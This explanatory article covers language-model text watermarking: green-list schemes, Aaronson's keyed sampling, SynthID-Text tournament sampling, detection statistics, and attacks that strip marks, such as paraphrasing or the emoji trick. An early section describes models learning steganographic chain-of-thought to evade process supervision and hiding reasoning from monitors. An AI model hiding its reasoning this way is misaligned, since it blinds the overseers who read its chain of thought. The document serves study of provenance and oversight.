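# Text watermarks applied by the sampler and information hiding learned by the language model

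## Where a hidden signal in generated text can come from

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in machine-written text that readers do not notice but that someone with a secret number, the key, can test for. It is mainly used to establish provenance, that is, whether a given AI system produced a passage. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described SynthID-Text, the scheme that Google built into its Gemini chatbot in what they believe was the first deployment at scale. In August 2026, the month European marking rules took effect, Anthropic announced a version of the same scheme for its Claude models in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

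Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking content, is far older than text watermarking and shares some of its mathematics. A language model can hide messages in its own text without any watermarking code. Watermarks and hidden messages are both carried by the choice of words, so the text alone may not show whether the sampler or the model put the signal there. Telling them apart requires looking at how a language model generates text.

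### From context to next word

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, put its typical size at 50,000 or more; Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, a lecture from August 2026, gives about 250,000 for current models. At every step the model takes in the whole text so far, prompt included, and returns one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, where l(k) is the logit of token k and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

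p(k) = exp(l(k)) / Σ exp(l(j))

Anthropic gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". Suppose only four words have any real chance of coming next. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the last two columns are explained shortly.

| Next word | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 2.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 | 1.00 |
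| overcast | 1.79 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 1.74 |
| gloomy | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 | 2.74 |
| cloudy | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 | 4.32 |

The exponentials add up to 20, and dividing each by 20 gives the probabilities, which are the model's final output. The sampler, ordinary code that runs outside the model's weights, then uses them to choose one of the four words. One simple way is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and draw a random number in that range. A draw of 0.62 lands in the stretch for "overcast", so the sampler appends that word. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the sampler picks an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

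Most services adjust the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature is a number they divide the logits by before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "grey" in the example rises to 0.68 and that of "cloudy" falls below 0.01. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to p. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token instead of drawing one.

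Researchers who train models with rewards call the trained model a policy, meaning the thing that chooses outputs. Its weights and input determine its behaviour. In the weather example, the policy produces the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sampler uses them to pick "overcast".

How much signal the sampler can hide depends on entropy, which measures in bits how much freedom is left in the choice. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines the empirical entropy of an outcome as −log₂ of its probability, roughly the number of random bits needed to draw it. The last column of the table lists these values. Their average, weighted by probability, is the Shannon entropy, which is about 1.65 bits here and about 1.17 at temperature 0.5. It is close to zero after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", another of Anthropic's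 examples, because only "Mathematica" fits.

A watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two reasons why low-entropy text is hard to mark. People and machines complete it in the same way, so their text is hard to tell apart, and any departure from the expected token damages the text. Program code therefore tends to carry less of a mark than an essay, and very short passages may carry too little to detect.

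### Keys, watermarks and hidden messages

The sampler can get its 0.62 from a pseudorandom function instead of a true source of randomness. Such a function takes a secret key and some input and quickly returns a number. Anyone with the key can recompute the number, but someone without it has no feasible way to tell the outputs from pure chance. Christ and colleagues state this condition formally: for every test that runs in reasonable time, the chance of a given verdict is almost the same whether the test is run on the pseudorandom function or a truly random one.

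In SynthID-Text, the function takes the key and the last four tokens as input. If each word were one token, the sampler would feed in the key and "today was cold and", get, say, 0.62, and pick "overcast". Four other words would give a different number, so the watermark does not consistently favor "overcast" over "grey". *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a related watermark, explains that the sampler still draws from the model's original distribution but uses randomness derived from the key and the context instead of true randomness. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players read their moves off the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game is just as random to play, but someone who knows pi can check the record of moves afterwards.

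One word can't show that a text is watermarked, because an unmarked draw would also have produced "overcast" 30% of the time. The evidence builds up over many positions, and practical schemes score the tokens in a way that a detector can check without knowing the prompt or the model's probabilities.

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. The first generates the secret key, the second answers prompts with marked text, and the third takes a text and the key and returns true or false. They require soundness (text that arose independently of the key almost never tests positive) and completeness (marked text with enough empirical entropy almost always does). This definition leaves open where in the system the marking happens. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) defines a watermark more narrowly, as a decoder that takes a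 secret key and the model's distribution and produces a text. This definition fits every scheme that works in the sampler, but it excludes marks that come from the weights themselves because it places the marking outside the model.

Steganography adds a message and a requirement of secrecy. Christ and colleagues describe it as encoding a hidden message so that a recipient with the key can read it and an eavesdropper cannot determine whether there is one. The information that a hidden signal carries is its payload. The simplest watermark is called "zero-bit" because it has no payload, and detecting it reveals only that the mark is present. A watermark's existence can also be public, as with the one Anthropic announced, whereas a steganographic message has failed once an observer knows that it exists. But a watermark can also carry a payload. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language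 Models* (2026) embeds one of many bits through the sampler by cutting it into segments and letting each token carry one segment.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Encoded reasoning, in the broad sense, is written reasoning whose real content is in a form that its readers cannot see, whether the text is illegible or disguised. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) use narrower terms in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They reserve "encoded reasoning" for steps in an illegible format that makes no attempt to look innocent. They call it "steganographic reasoning" when a model works on one topic in text that appears to be about another, and "steganographic messaging" when the model hides information it already has, with no computation in the hidden text.

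### Five places where a signal can enter

**The sampler.** SynthID-Text changes only the sampling step, not training, so a provider can add it to an existing model. The provider usually runs the sampler and holds the key, but *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2024) presents a scheme that needs only the ability to sample from the model, so a customer can apply it too.

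Users of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run the sampler themselves and can leave the watermark out. On a closed service, a customer can still weaken the watermark by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older Claude models whose output may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. The same page describes the watermark as applied "at the model level". This means that every product offering the model includes the watermark, not that the model has learned it. By Anthropic's account, the method changes only the source of the randomness used in sampling.

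A developer can put a watermark into a language model by editing its weights directly. The model's last layer multiplies an internal state h by a matrix U to get the logits. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds an offset ΔW to U before release, so the published model computes (U + ΔW)h and its logits are already shifted. In the weather example, a shift of +1 for "overcast" would raise its probability from 0.30 to 0.54. The generated text then carries the mark even though the user's own sampler draws as usual. The developer calculates the offset without fine-tuning the model, but has to keep the original U private, since anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the mark.

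A hidden signal can come from training. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn a watermark by imitation. They started with a teacher model watermarked by its sampler, and trained a student model either to match the teacher's watermarked probabilities or to imitate its watermarked text. The student then produced detectable watermarks under ordinary sampling, because it had learned the encoding as part of its own behavior. Further fine-tuning on normal text removed this ability.

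A hidden signal can come from an instruction in the prompt. *In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to watermark text this way without changing the model's weights or the sampler. One instruction tells the model to begin successive sentences with the letters of a secret string, and another tells it to favour words that start with certain letters. In the paper's case study on academic peer review, conference organisers put the instruction into a submitted manuscript in white text, so a reviewer who gives the file to a chatbot gets back a watermarked review. The model encodes the mark itself, using a key it can see in the prompt. It was not trained for watermarking and relies on its general ability to follow instructions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that success depends heavily on how capable the model is.

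Training pressure can also produce a signal that no one asked for, even if the model doesn't intend it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models penalised for what they wrote in their chain of thought learned an encoding that avoided the penalties and still served the task. Such a signal may be read by another model, or by the same model a few hundred tokens later. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) surveys the known routes to encoded reasoning, which include fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and optimisation against a monitoring system. Researchers have also elicited hidden reasoning by giving a model a code and telling it to use it, which is similar to Liu and colleagues' prompts.

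| Where the signal enters | Who holds the key | What computes the signal | What a detector or reader learns | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | Usually the provider; sometimes a customer | Sampling code outside the model | That the mark is present; in some schemes also a payload | Whoever runs the sampler, so the user if the weights are open |
| Direct edit of the weights | The developer | The edited weights, in ordinary use | That the edited model probably wrote the text | No one by removing sampling code; someone who alters the weights may manage it |
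| Training | Whoever set up the teacher's mark | The trained weights | That the mark is present | Anyone who fine-tunes the model on normal text |
| Instruction in the prompt | The author of the instruction, who shares it with the detector | The model, by following the instruction | That a model probably processed the instruction | Anyone who finds the instruction and deletes it |
| The policy's own initiative | Possibly no one; any code is in the weights or the context | The model, through its choice of words | Whatever the text encodes, for a reader that can decode it | No one has a switch; retraining or paraphrasing the text may break the code |

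The table leaves out signals that do not arise while the model writes. A program can swap synonyms or insert invisible characters in a finished text, and a provider can attach a signed label to a file's metadata. Commercial AI detectors use no key and look for habits of phrasing that no one added deliberately.

### What provenance asks of the model

A watermark applied by the sampler needs only entropy from the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models and models trained on human feedback tend to provide less entropy, which weakens the watermark. But the model does not handle the key, and the same pattern would appear in the output of a model that could not hide information. Editing the weights directly can also add a watermark without teaching the model a task. When a watermark is trained into the model or requested in the prompt, the model does the encoding itself.

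Open-weight models raise the practical question of whether any legitimate need to trace text to its source requires a model to learn covert encoding. Users of these models control the sampler, so a developer who wants the text marked has to put the mark into the weights.

Where a hidden signal comes from matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading their chain of thought. Some tasks take so many steps that a model has to write them down. Schulz and colleagues explain that supervisors would like to infer that a model is probably not doing such a task if the steps are missing from its written reasoning. This inference fails if the steps are hidden in the text. According to Schulz and colleagues, no one has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model. In their experiments, models readily learned to hide messages. Hidden reasoning was much harder to learn, but models could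 still learn it when the cover task made hiding convenient. A provider therefore has a reason to prefer a mechanism that leaves the model out of the encoding, if one meets the need.

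## Green-list watermarks: favouring a keyed set of tokens

In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023, the sampler does all the encoding. At every step it uses a key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than chance would give, and anyone with the key can redo the division at each position and count them. Researchers still build on the scheme. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026), for instance, adapts it to program code.

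### How the sampler adds the mark

Two numbers control the watermark. Gamma (γ) is the share of the vocabulary that is green, and delta (δ) is the amount that the sampler adds to the green logits. For each new token, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model takes in the text so far and returns its logits.
2. The sampler feeds the key and the last h tokens into a pseudorandom function. The number h is the context width, which was 1 in the original experiments.
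3. The sampler uses the output to shuffle the vocabulary. It puts a share γ of the tokens on the green list and the rest on the red list.
4. It adds δ to the logit of every green token, leaves the red logits alone, and applies the softmax.
5. It draws a token from the new probabilities and appends it to the text. The last h tokens are now different, so the next step gets a new green list.

In the weather example, suppose that "grey" lands on the red list and the other three words on the green list. With δ = 2, the numbers change like this:

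| Next word | List | Logit | Logit after adding δ | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | red | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| overcast | green | 1.79 | 3.79 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| gloomy | green | 1.10 | 3.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| cloudy | green | 0 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The three green words had a combined probability of 0.50 and now have 0.88. In general, if the green tokens together have probability P before the change, they have P′ after it:

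P′ = e^δ P / (1 − P + e^δ P)

For δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.39. The gain depends on which words are green. If each of the four words is equally likely to be green or red, the sampler picks a green one 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for someone writing without the key.

The same formula explains why a forced choice carries almost no mark. In the "Principia…" example, the model might give "Mathematica" a probability of 0.99. If "Mathematica" is red and everything else is green, the green probability rises from 0.01 to only 0.07, and the sampler still picks the red word 93% of the time. If the colours are reversed, the green probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999. Averaged over many keys, the token comes out green about 52% of the time, barely more often than in unmarked text.

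The watermark can still cause errors when only one word makes sense. If that word is red, the sampler picks a different word 7 times in 100 instead of once. This is a bigger problem for code than for essays, because a single wrong token can break a program.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues started from a stricter rule that banned red tokens. Under that rule, the model could never write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" was red on the list for "Barack". Adding δ instead allows red tokens but still changes the model's probabilities. Averaged over keys, the probability of "grey" falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, because the bias makes uneven probabilities more even. Schemes that change only the source of randomness avoid this shift, and Anthropic describes its version of SynthID-Text as one of them.

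### Testing a text

To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens, recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs only the key, γ and h, so detection is fast and takes little compute.

The test starts from the assumption that the writer knew nothing of the key. Each token then has a chance γ of being green. Out of T tokens, about γT should be green, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ). If the detector counts G green tokens, the z-score says how many standard deviations G lies above the expected number:

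z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 130 tokens are green, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score at least that high about once in 100,000 tries, which is the one-sided p-value under a normal approximation to the count. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026) instead computes the exact binomial probability, which is slightly higher here, at 1.3 in 100,000.

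Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a threshold of z = 4, which a 200-token text reaches with 129 green tokens. In theory, the test flags 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts at this threshold, so a service that ran it on a million human-written texts would flag about 30 of them. The probability that a human wrote a text also depends on how common marked text is among the texts tested, so the p-value alone doesn't give that probability.

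Short passages fail because the z-score grows only with the square root of the length. If 65% of the tokens are green, as in the worked example, 25 tokens give an average z of 1.5 and 100 tokens give 3. It takes about 178 tokens to reach 4. For a green rate r, the length needed is:

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (r − γ)²

At a green rate of 80%, this comes to about 45 tokens. A text made up only of forced choices like "Mathematica" would need well over 10,000. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a follow-up to the original paper, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) therefore argue for judging a detector by how much text it needs instead of by a single accuracy figure.

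### Repeated text and false positives

The test assumes that the colours of different tokens are independent, but repeated text violates this assumption because the same context always produces the same green list. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a biography that names Barack Obama forty times has forty green tokens that all come from one random assignment.

This can invalidate the test even on short texts. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an unmarked text of 256 tokens about a genus of insects. With γ = 0.25 and h = 2, its repeated tokens produced a false positive with a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The remedy is to score each combination of context and token only once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested this, and they note that it can also make the detector more sensitive, since repeated phrases tend to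 be forced choices that dilute the count. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), the remedy works even with h = 0, where a single green list serves the whole text.

In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked how well the corrected test matches the theory, which predicts that a threshold of 3.09 will flag 0.1% of unmarked texts. Without the correction, they needed a higher threshold to get down to that rate at every text length they tried. With the correction, the required threshold settled at 3.09 for longer texts but stayed closer to 4 for short ones, because the normal approximation is less accurate there.

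### What the first experiments found

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model. They had the model continue the openings of news-like web texts, writing about 200 tokens for each. Every row below covers roughly 500 texts, with tokens drawn at random from the biased probabilities.

| δ | γ | Marked texts detected at z = 4 | Marked texts detected at z = 5 |
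|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% |

None of these runs flagged a human-written text, but a few hundred texts per run are far too few to confirm a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

Most of the texts the detector missed had low entropy. In the three quarters of the sample with the highest entropy, it found every marked text at δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. The missed texts included a near-copy of a sports interview that the model had apparently memorised and a hockey report full of dates and scores in a fixed format. The paper derives a lower bound on the number of green tokens from the entropy of the text. For the average text in this sample, the bound is 142 out of 200, and the actual average was 159.5.

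In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the weakest marks in GitHub code and also a reduced signal in legal texts, whose formatting restricts the model. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, produced weaker marks than LLaMA on every type of text. In one experiment with Vicuna, they had to raise δ from 2 to 4 to get a strong enough initial mark.

The original paper measured text quality by perplexity, which is higher when a second, larger model assigns the text a lower probability. A larger δ or a smaller γ strengthens the watermark but can distort the text. The damage is greatest at moderate entropy. If all tokens are equally likely, picking a green one does not reduce quality, and if only one token fits, the bias rarely changes the outcome. The paper describes the loss of quality at δ = 2 as negligible.

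In their own test on trivia questions, though, the watermark lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 33.6% for one model and from 29.6% to 25.9% for another. The watermarked answers were also too short to test, with average z-scores of only 0.40 and 0.26. The researchers call this close to a worst case, since the answers ran to 5 or 10 tokens and the sampler always took the top-scoring token. In the follow-up, which used longer answers from a chat version of Llama 2 and graded them more leniently, accuracy hardly changed (52.3% without the watermark, 51.7% with it).

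### What later comparisons found

*WaterSearch* (2025) reviews later studies that used benchmarks or had another language model judge the text. These found noticeable losses of quality in short texts, reasoning and low-entropy tasks, whereas the early perplexity tests had suggested little harm. Perplexity can easily miss such losses because a single wrong digit or variable name barely affects the average over a whole text.

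The clearest numbers come from program code. In *Invisible Entropy*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several watermarks on StarCoder, a code-writing model, using two standard sets of Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They measured how many tasks the model solved at the first attempt, and how many watermarked programs the detector found while flagging fewer than 5% of the unmarked ones.

| Method | HumanEval tasks solved | HumanEval programs detected | MBPP tasks solved | MBPP programs detected |
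|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Green lists at every token | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| Invisible Entropy | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

With the original scheme, StarCoder produced about a quarter fewer correct solutions on HumanEval and more than a third fewer on MBPP. Detection also missed about three in ten watermarked programs, even though the test allowed far more false positives than a threshold of z = 4 does.

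SWEET, an earlier variant, marks only high-entropy tokens. This saves many of the lost solutions, but the detector must run the original model to work out which tokens count, so detection now requires more compute and access to the model. Gu and colleagues replace the model with a small network that predicts whether entropy is high, and get similar results with less than 1% of the parameters. On MBPP, both variants detect fewer programs than the original scheme.

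These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, and StarCoder is much worse at coding than current models, so the exact losses may not generalise. But their direction matches what the formula predicts for text with many forced choices.

The losses are smaller on some newer models. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) tests a modified green-list scheme called "near-tie" on four open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. It reports a better balance between detection and quality on all four, measured by both perplexity and a judging model. The improvement in perplexity was smaller on one of them, Gemma-2-9B, because most existing methods already did little damage there.

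### How many preceding tokens to use

A smaller context width h helps the watermark survive edits but makes the green lists harder to keep secret. With h = 1, changing one token can change the colour of that token and the next. With h = 5, the change gives the next five tokens new green lists, and at γ = 0.5 about half of them turn red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this attack amplification and recommend a width of 2 or 3 for the basic scheme.

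A long text with h = 1 can remain detectable after many edits. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the most damaging places in a text of 1,000 green tokens, at most 400 tokens turn red, and z is still about 6.3. Real marked text starts with fewer green tokens, so it tolerates fewer edits. In an experiment with 200-token texts, a smaller language model without access to the key replaced words at random positions. Replacing 10% of the words lowered detection from 98.4% to 81.9%. Replacing 30% lowered it to 35.3% but roughly tripled the text's perplexity.

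Part of the mark can survive a full rewrite because people and models reuse phrases. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase marked texts of 600 tokens, which shortened them to about 300. They report an AUC above 0.9 after paraphrasing, meaning that a marked text outscored an unmarked one more than 90% of the time. They also recruited 14 graduate students to rewrite marked passages by hand and offered gift certificates to those who best removed the mark. The students removed it more effectively than the machines, but the detector still found it after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

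A longer window makes the lists harder to discover. With h = 1, an observer can collect a large amount of marked text and count which tokens follow a given token. Those that appear less often than expected are probably red after that token. Mapping every list by querying a detector would take about |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 2.5 billion tokens at h = 1 and 125 trillion at h = 2. An attacker who has the lists can write a paraphrase that avoids green tokens, and could do useful damage with only some of them.

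At the extreme, a window of zero gives a list that never changes, so edits can't disturb it. In a robustness test, *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.90 for Unigram, a watermark of this type, and 0.82 for the original scheme with the same δ. (F1 combines missed marks and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) But an observer could infer a fixed list from word frequencies alone.

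Kirchenbauer and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids part of the trade-off. The sampler hashes each candidate token together with each of the last h tokens, and the smallest result determines the candidate's colour. Changing one of those h tokens has only a 1/h chance of affecting the colour, and an observer can't easily tell which of them determined it. In the follow-up, a version of this rule with h = 4 withstood paraphrasing better than the basic scheme with h = 1 and produced equally varied text.

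No choice of window stops every attack. A user can ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. With h = 1, each word's green list depended on the emoji before it, so the remaining words have essentially random colours when tested.

### What the model contributes

In all of these variants, the model computes its logits without receiving the key or the green list, and the sampler then adds δ. The chosen token goes back into the model as part of the text, but without a label showing its colour. The provider can replace the key, raise δ for a suspicious account or switch off the watermark without changing the model's weights. A model trained to imitate green lists, by contrast, computes the watermark itself.

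## Keyed random choice and tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Some watermarks avoid the green list's shift in probabilities by using a key to control only the random draw. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, proposed a rule of this kind in 2022 and made it public that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he writes that people found it counterintuitive that this doesn't reduce the quality of the output. In an August 2026 post, *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he explains that nearly every answer was already one draw from an enormous number of about equally good answers, so the sampler can embed a signal by steering among them without an ordinary user noticing.

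### Choosing the token with the largest r^(1/p)

At each step, the sampler uses the key and the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary its own pseudorandom number r between 0 and 1. It raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and picks the token with the largest result. With invented values of r, the weather example looks like this:

| Next word | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
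|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

"Cloudy" has the highest r, at 0.90, but because its probability is low, the sampler raises r to the power of 20. This gives 0.12, so the sampler picks "overcast" instead.

Over many keys, each word still wins exactly as often as the model intended. The chance that r^(1/p) falls below some value x is x^p. For "grey" to win with the value x, all the other words must fall below x, and since their probabilities add up to 1 − p, the chance of that is x^(1−p). The total chance that "grey" wins is therefore:

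∫ p x^(p−1) · x^(1−p) dx = ∫ p dx = p, with x running from 0 to 1

Someone with the key can recompute r for every token in a text. The winning tokens tend to have a high r, whereas in text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a descendant of this scheme, gives the usual score for a token as −ln(1 − r), which is 1.71 for "overcast" in this example. The detector adds up the scores without using p.

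In unmarked text, each token's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the total for 200 tokens is about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text, the mean is higher when the choice of token is freer. In the weather example it is about 1.89, so 200 such tokens would total about 378, more than 12 standard deviations above the total expected for unmarked text. On the same text, the green lists of the previous section, with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, would reach a z-score of about 7.6. On forced choices, Aaronson's rule does little better than green lists. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 0.99, the mean score is only 1.05.

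Once the key and the context are fixed, the rule leaves nothing to chance, so the same prompt always leads to the same answer. Later schemes restore some randomness. TextSeal, also from Meta, picks one of two keys with equal probability at every token. The detector has no record of which key was used, so it averages the scores for both, which halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. A text must then be about twice as long to give the same z-score. AutoMark, a related scheme, instead blends each keyed number with fresh noise. According to Sander and colleagues, the evidence a token provides in any scheme of this family cannot exceed the entropy that the key takes away from it.

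OpenAI never deployed Aaronson's method. By his account, one worry was that customers would dislike the idea of watermarking and leave for a competitor.

### How the tournament picks a word

Google's SynthID-Text keeps some of the randomness by drawing several candidates from the model and using the key only to choose among them. The procedure for each new token, which Dathathri and colleagues call tournament sampling, is as follows:

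1. The sampler hashes the key and the last four tokens into a seed.
2. It uses the seed to set up m functions, g₁ to g_m, one for each layer of the tournament. Each function assigns every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom bit, 0 or 1.
3. It draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities. The same word can come up several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher bit under g₁ goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
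5. It pairs the winners again and compares them under g₂, and so on until only one candidate remains. That candidate becomes the next token.

A single layer with two candidates shows the effect. Suppose g₁ gives the bit 1 to "grey" and "cloudy" and the bit 0 to "overcast" and "gloomy". Let g be a word's bit and P1 the total probability of the words with bit 1, which is 0.55 here.

"Grey" can win in several ways. Both candidates may be "grey", with probability p². One may be "grey" and the other a different word with bit 1, which has probability 2p(P1 − p), and "grey" wins half of these ties. Or the other candidate may have bit 0, which has probability 2p(1 − P1), and "grey" always wins. Added up, this is p(2 − P1). A word with bit 0 never beats a word with bit 1, so its probability comes to p(1 − P1). One formula covers both cases:

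new probability = p(1 + g − P1)

| Next word | Bit | Original probability | After one layer | If all bits were reversed | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 1 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0 | 0.30 | 0.135 | 0.465 | 0.30 |
| gloomy | 0 | 0.15 | 0.0675 | 0.2325 | 0.15 |
| cloudy | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0725 | 0.0275 | 0.05 |

The combined probability of the words with bit 1 has risen from 0.55 to about 0.80. For this key and context, the distribution is tilted toward those words, just as a green list tilts it toward green words.

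Averaged over keys, the new probability equals the original probability p. A random key is just as likely to produce a given set of bits as its opposite. Reversing the bits turns g into 1 − g and P1 into 1 − P1, which changes the new probability from p(1 + g − P1) to p(1 − g + P1). The average of these two is p. Every possible set of bits pairs with its opposite in this way, so the average over all sets is also p. The same holds with more layers, because each layer has its own independent bits and redistributes the probabilities that the previous layer produced.

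The cancellation is exact only when each match has two candidates. With three, the probability of "grey" would drop from 0.50 to about 0.48 on average over keys. Dathathri and colleagues offer larger matches as a "distortionary" setting, which marks text more strongly but somewhat reduces its quality. Google's deployed version uses two candidates per match.

Most of the experiments used m = 30, so running the tournament literally would mean drawing more than a billion candidates for each token. Instead, the sampler can apply the formula to the whole list of probabilities 30 times, once per layer, and then draw a single token from the result. This token has the same distribution as the winner of a full tournament.

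### What repeated contexts do to the guarantee

The calculation above covers one token, and Dathathri and colleagues call the property it shows single-token non-distortion. They point out that other papers had used "non-distortionary" and similar terms for several different guarantees. A stronger guarantee requires every complete answer to keep its original probability when averaged over keys. The strongest extends this to a series of answers.

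When the same context comes up twice, a scheme can satisfy the weakest version and fail the others, because each continuation can have the right probabilities on its own while the pair does not. Suppose the weather phrase appears twice in an answer, and the model gives the same four probabilities both times. Without a watermark, the two continuations match with probability 0.365, the sum of the squared probabilities. A one-layer tournament uses the same bits both times, which raises the probability of a match to 0.412, averaged over keys. Under Aaronson's rule, the probability is 1.

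In a long answer, this can cause visible repetition. A word that wins once after a phrase is more likely to win the next time the phrase appears, which makes the phrase itself more likely to recur, and the text may start to loop.

SynthID-Text prevents this by keeping a list of the four-token contexts it has already used in the current answer. When one recurs, the sampler draws the next token from the model's probabilities with ordinary randomness. Dathathri and colleagues call this repeated context masking and show that it preserves the distribution of a whole answer. The drawback is that the skipped positions carry no watermark.

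The protection normally covers only a single answer. If a thousand people ask the same question, the sampler starts each answer with the same key and an empty list of used contexts, so the answers resemble one another more than unmarked ones would. Dathathri and colleagues report this loss of variety for the setting they used. The sampler could also store contexts from the last K answers, which would preserve the distribution over K answers together, but this requires more storage and computation and leaves fewer positions to mark. The guarantee also concerns averages over keys, while a provider may use one key for a long time. Whether an observer could notice the pattern under a fixed key is a separate question of cryptographic undetectability.

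### Scoring a text

To check a text, the detector recomputes the seed at every position and looks up the m bits of the token that appears there. The simplest score is the average of these bits. A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers gives 6,000 bits. In unmarked text, the share of 1s averages about 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points, so a share of 53% is more than four standard deviations above chance.

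The share of 1s in a layer depends on how often its matches bring together two different words. If both candidates are the same word, the winner has bit 1 half the time. If they are different words, the winner has bit 1 three quarters of the time, since it fails only when both bits are 0. In the first layer of the weather example, the two candidates are the same word with probability 0.365, so the share of 1s is:

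0.365 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.75 ≈ 0.659

In the second layer, winners of the first compete in pairs. The two candidates in a pair are the same word with an average probability of 0.412, which lowers the share to 0.647. In later layers, the remaining candidates are increasingly copies of one word, and the share approaches one half. For "Mathematica", which has a probability of 0.99, the share starts at 0.505.

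A plain average therefore suffers if the tournament has too many layers. Each layer adds T bits of noise for a text of T tokens, whether or not it adds any signal. If S is the sum over all m layers of how far the share of 1s exceeds one half, the z-score of the average is:

z = 2S√(T/m)

Extra layers improve detection as long as S grows faster than the square root of m. If the layers after the tenth carried no signal, going from 10 layers to 40 would halve the z-score, even though the marked text had lost none of its signal. More layers can then make detection worse, but only because the average weights all layers equally, whether or not they carry signal.

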